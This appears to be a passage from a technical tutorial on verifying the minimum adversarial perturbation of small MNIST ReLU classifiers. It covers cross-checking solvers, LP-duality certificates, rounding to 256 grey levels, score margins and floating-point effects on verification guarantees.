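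An attack can reveal a gross mistake in the lower bound with little computation, but a second exact solver gives better evidence. In *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020) extended Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, to search directly for the minimum distance instead of solving a series of overlapping yes-or-no problems. They compared it with Tjeng and colleagues' software and found that each was faster on some problems. They used the L-infinity distance, but an L1 objective is also linear. The two programs search in different ways, so they are unlikely to make the same numerical error on the same digit.

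To prove the minimum rigorously, we could check each discarded branch separately. Linear programming duality gives every relaxation a set of multipliers, like λ in the linear classifier, from which we can calculate a lower bound using only additions and multiplications. A checking program can round each operation downwards, so the bound remains valid despite the rounding. The program would need the multipliers for all the branches. On Fischetti and Jo's network with 46 hidden units, there would be about 20,000 sets per digit, which an ordinary computer could handle.

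The solvers' stopping tolerance adds only a small error. By default, both solvers stop once the best solution found is within 0.01% of the lower bound. If they report an optimum of 3.0, a picture at distance 2.9998 might still fool the classifier.

### Rounding to 256 grey levels

MNIST stores each pixel's brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, which Fischetti and Jo divide by 255. The solver can return values between these fractions, so saving its picture in the original format rounds some of the pixels. If the picture lies exactly on the boundary between two labels, this rounding can undo the misclassification.

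In the two-pixel network, the solver raises the first pixel to 0.7, which is 178.5 on the scale from 0 to 255. Rounding up to 179 gives B a score of about 0.608, and the network still returns B. Rounding down to 178 gives B 0.592, less than A's 0.6, so the network returns A again.

Requiring the target label to lead by a margin prevents this. Rounding changes a pixel by at most half a level, or 1/510. If k pixels have values between two levels and the largest slope near the picture is L, the target label's lead can shrink by at most k × L / 510. In the example this is 4 / 510, or about 0.008. Fischetti and Jo's 20% rule would require B to lead by 0.12, which is more than enough. But a 20% lead is a small difference when all the scores are close to zero, so requiring a fixed difference in scores gives better protection here too.

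Sparse changes help because k is small. Pixels that keep their original brightness or turn fully black or white are already on one of the 256 levels. So are pixels that change by Fischetti and Jo's limit of 0.2, which is exactly 51 levels. Only the few pixels that stop elsewhere need rounding. In an L2 solution, nearly every pixel needs rounding, and rounding erases changes of less than half a level.

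The solver considered every picture that the file format can store, so the lower bound needs no correction. The closest stored picture that fools the network may be slightly further away. Rounding each of the k pixels in the direction that favours the target label often gives such a picture, and adds at most k/255 to the distance. With five such pixels and a minimum of 3.0, the distance would be between 3.0 and 3.02. We still have to run the network on the rounded picture, because a change that helps the target against one label may hurt it against another. To get the exact answer, we could require every pixel to be a whole number of levels, but this would add 784 integer variables to the program.

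### The arithmetic of the network in use

A solver works with the network as a mathematical formula, while the network in use performs rounded calculations on a particular machine. Szász and colleagues point out that the results depend on the precision and order of the operations. In single precision, a common 32-bit number format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. The format cannot represent 16,777,217, so the 1 is lost when the computer adds first. When many processors share the work, the order can vary between runs.

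For a small digit classifier, these differences are normally tiny. A first-layer unit adds 784 products. In single precision, the worst rounding error of such a sum is about 0.00005 times the sum of the products' absolute values, and the typical error is much smaller. Errors this small won't affect a digit that the network classifies clearly. But a search without a margin looks for a picture on which two labels tie, where even a tiny error can decide the label.

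Because of rounding errors, we need a stricter condition to confirm that the altered picture fools the network in use, and a looser one to confirm that no closer picture does. Suppose rounding never changes the difference between two scores by more than 0.01. For the first check, we require the target label to lead by more than 0.01. For the second, we search for pictures on which the target label's score is at most 0.01 below the true label's. In the two-pixel network, this search gives a distance of 0.1975 instead of 0.2. Fischetti and Jo's 20% margin helps only with the first check, because it makes the reported minimum larger.

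Szász and colleagues prove that a guarantee for the exact formula need not hold for the network in use. In their experiments, every verifier they tested gave guarantees that failed once the network ran in a particular computing environment. They built the networks to cause such failures, so their results don't show how often an ordinarily trained digit classifier would fail. But the possibility matters if the network comes from someone we don't trust.

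Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not solve the problem, because the deployed network would still round its results. The verifier has to account for the network's precision and every possible order of its operations, which Szász and colleagues argue is much harder to compute. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, as an alternative with a known limit on the rounding error. For a network with 24 hidden units, it would also be practical to fix the order of all operations and calculate an error limit for that order alone.
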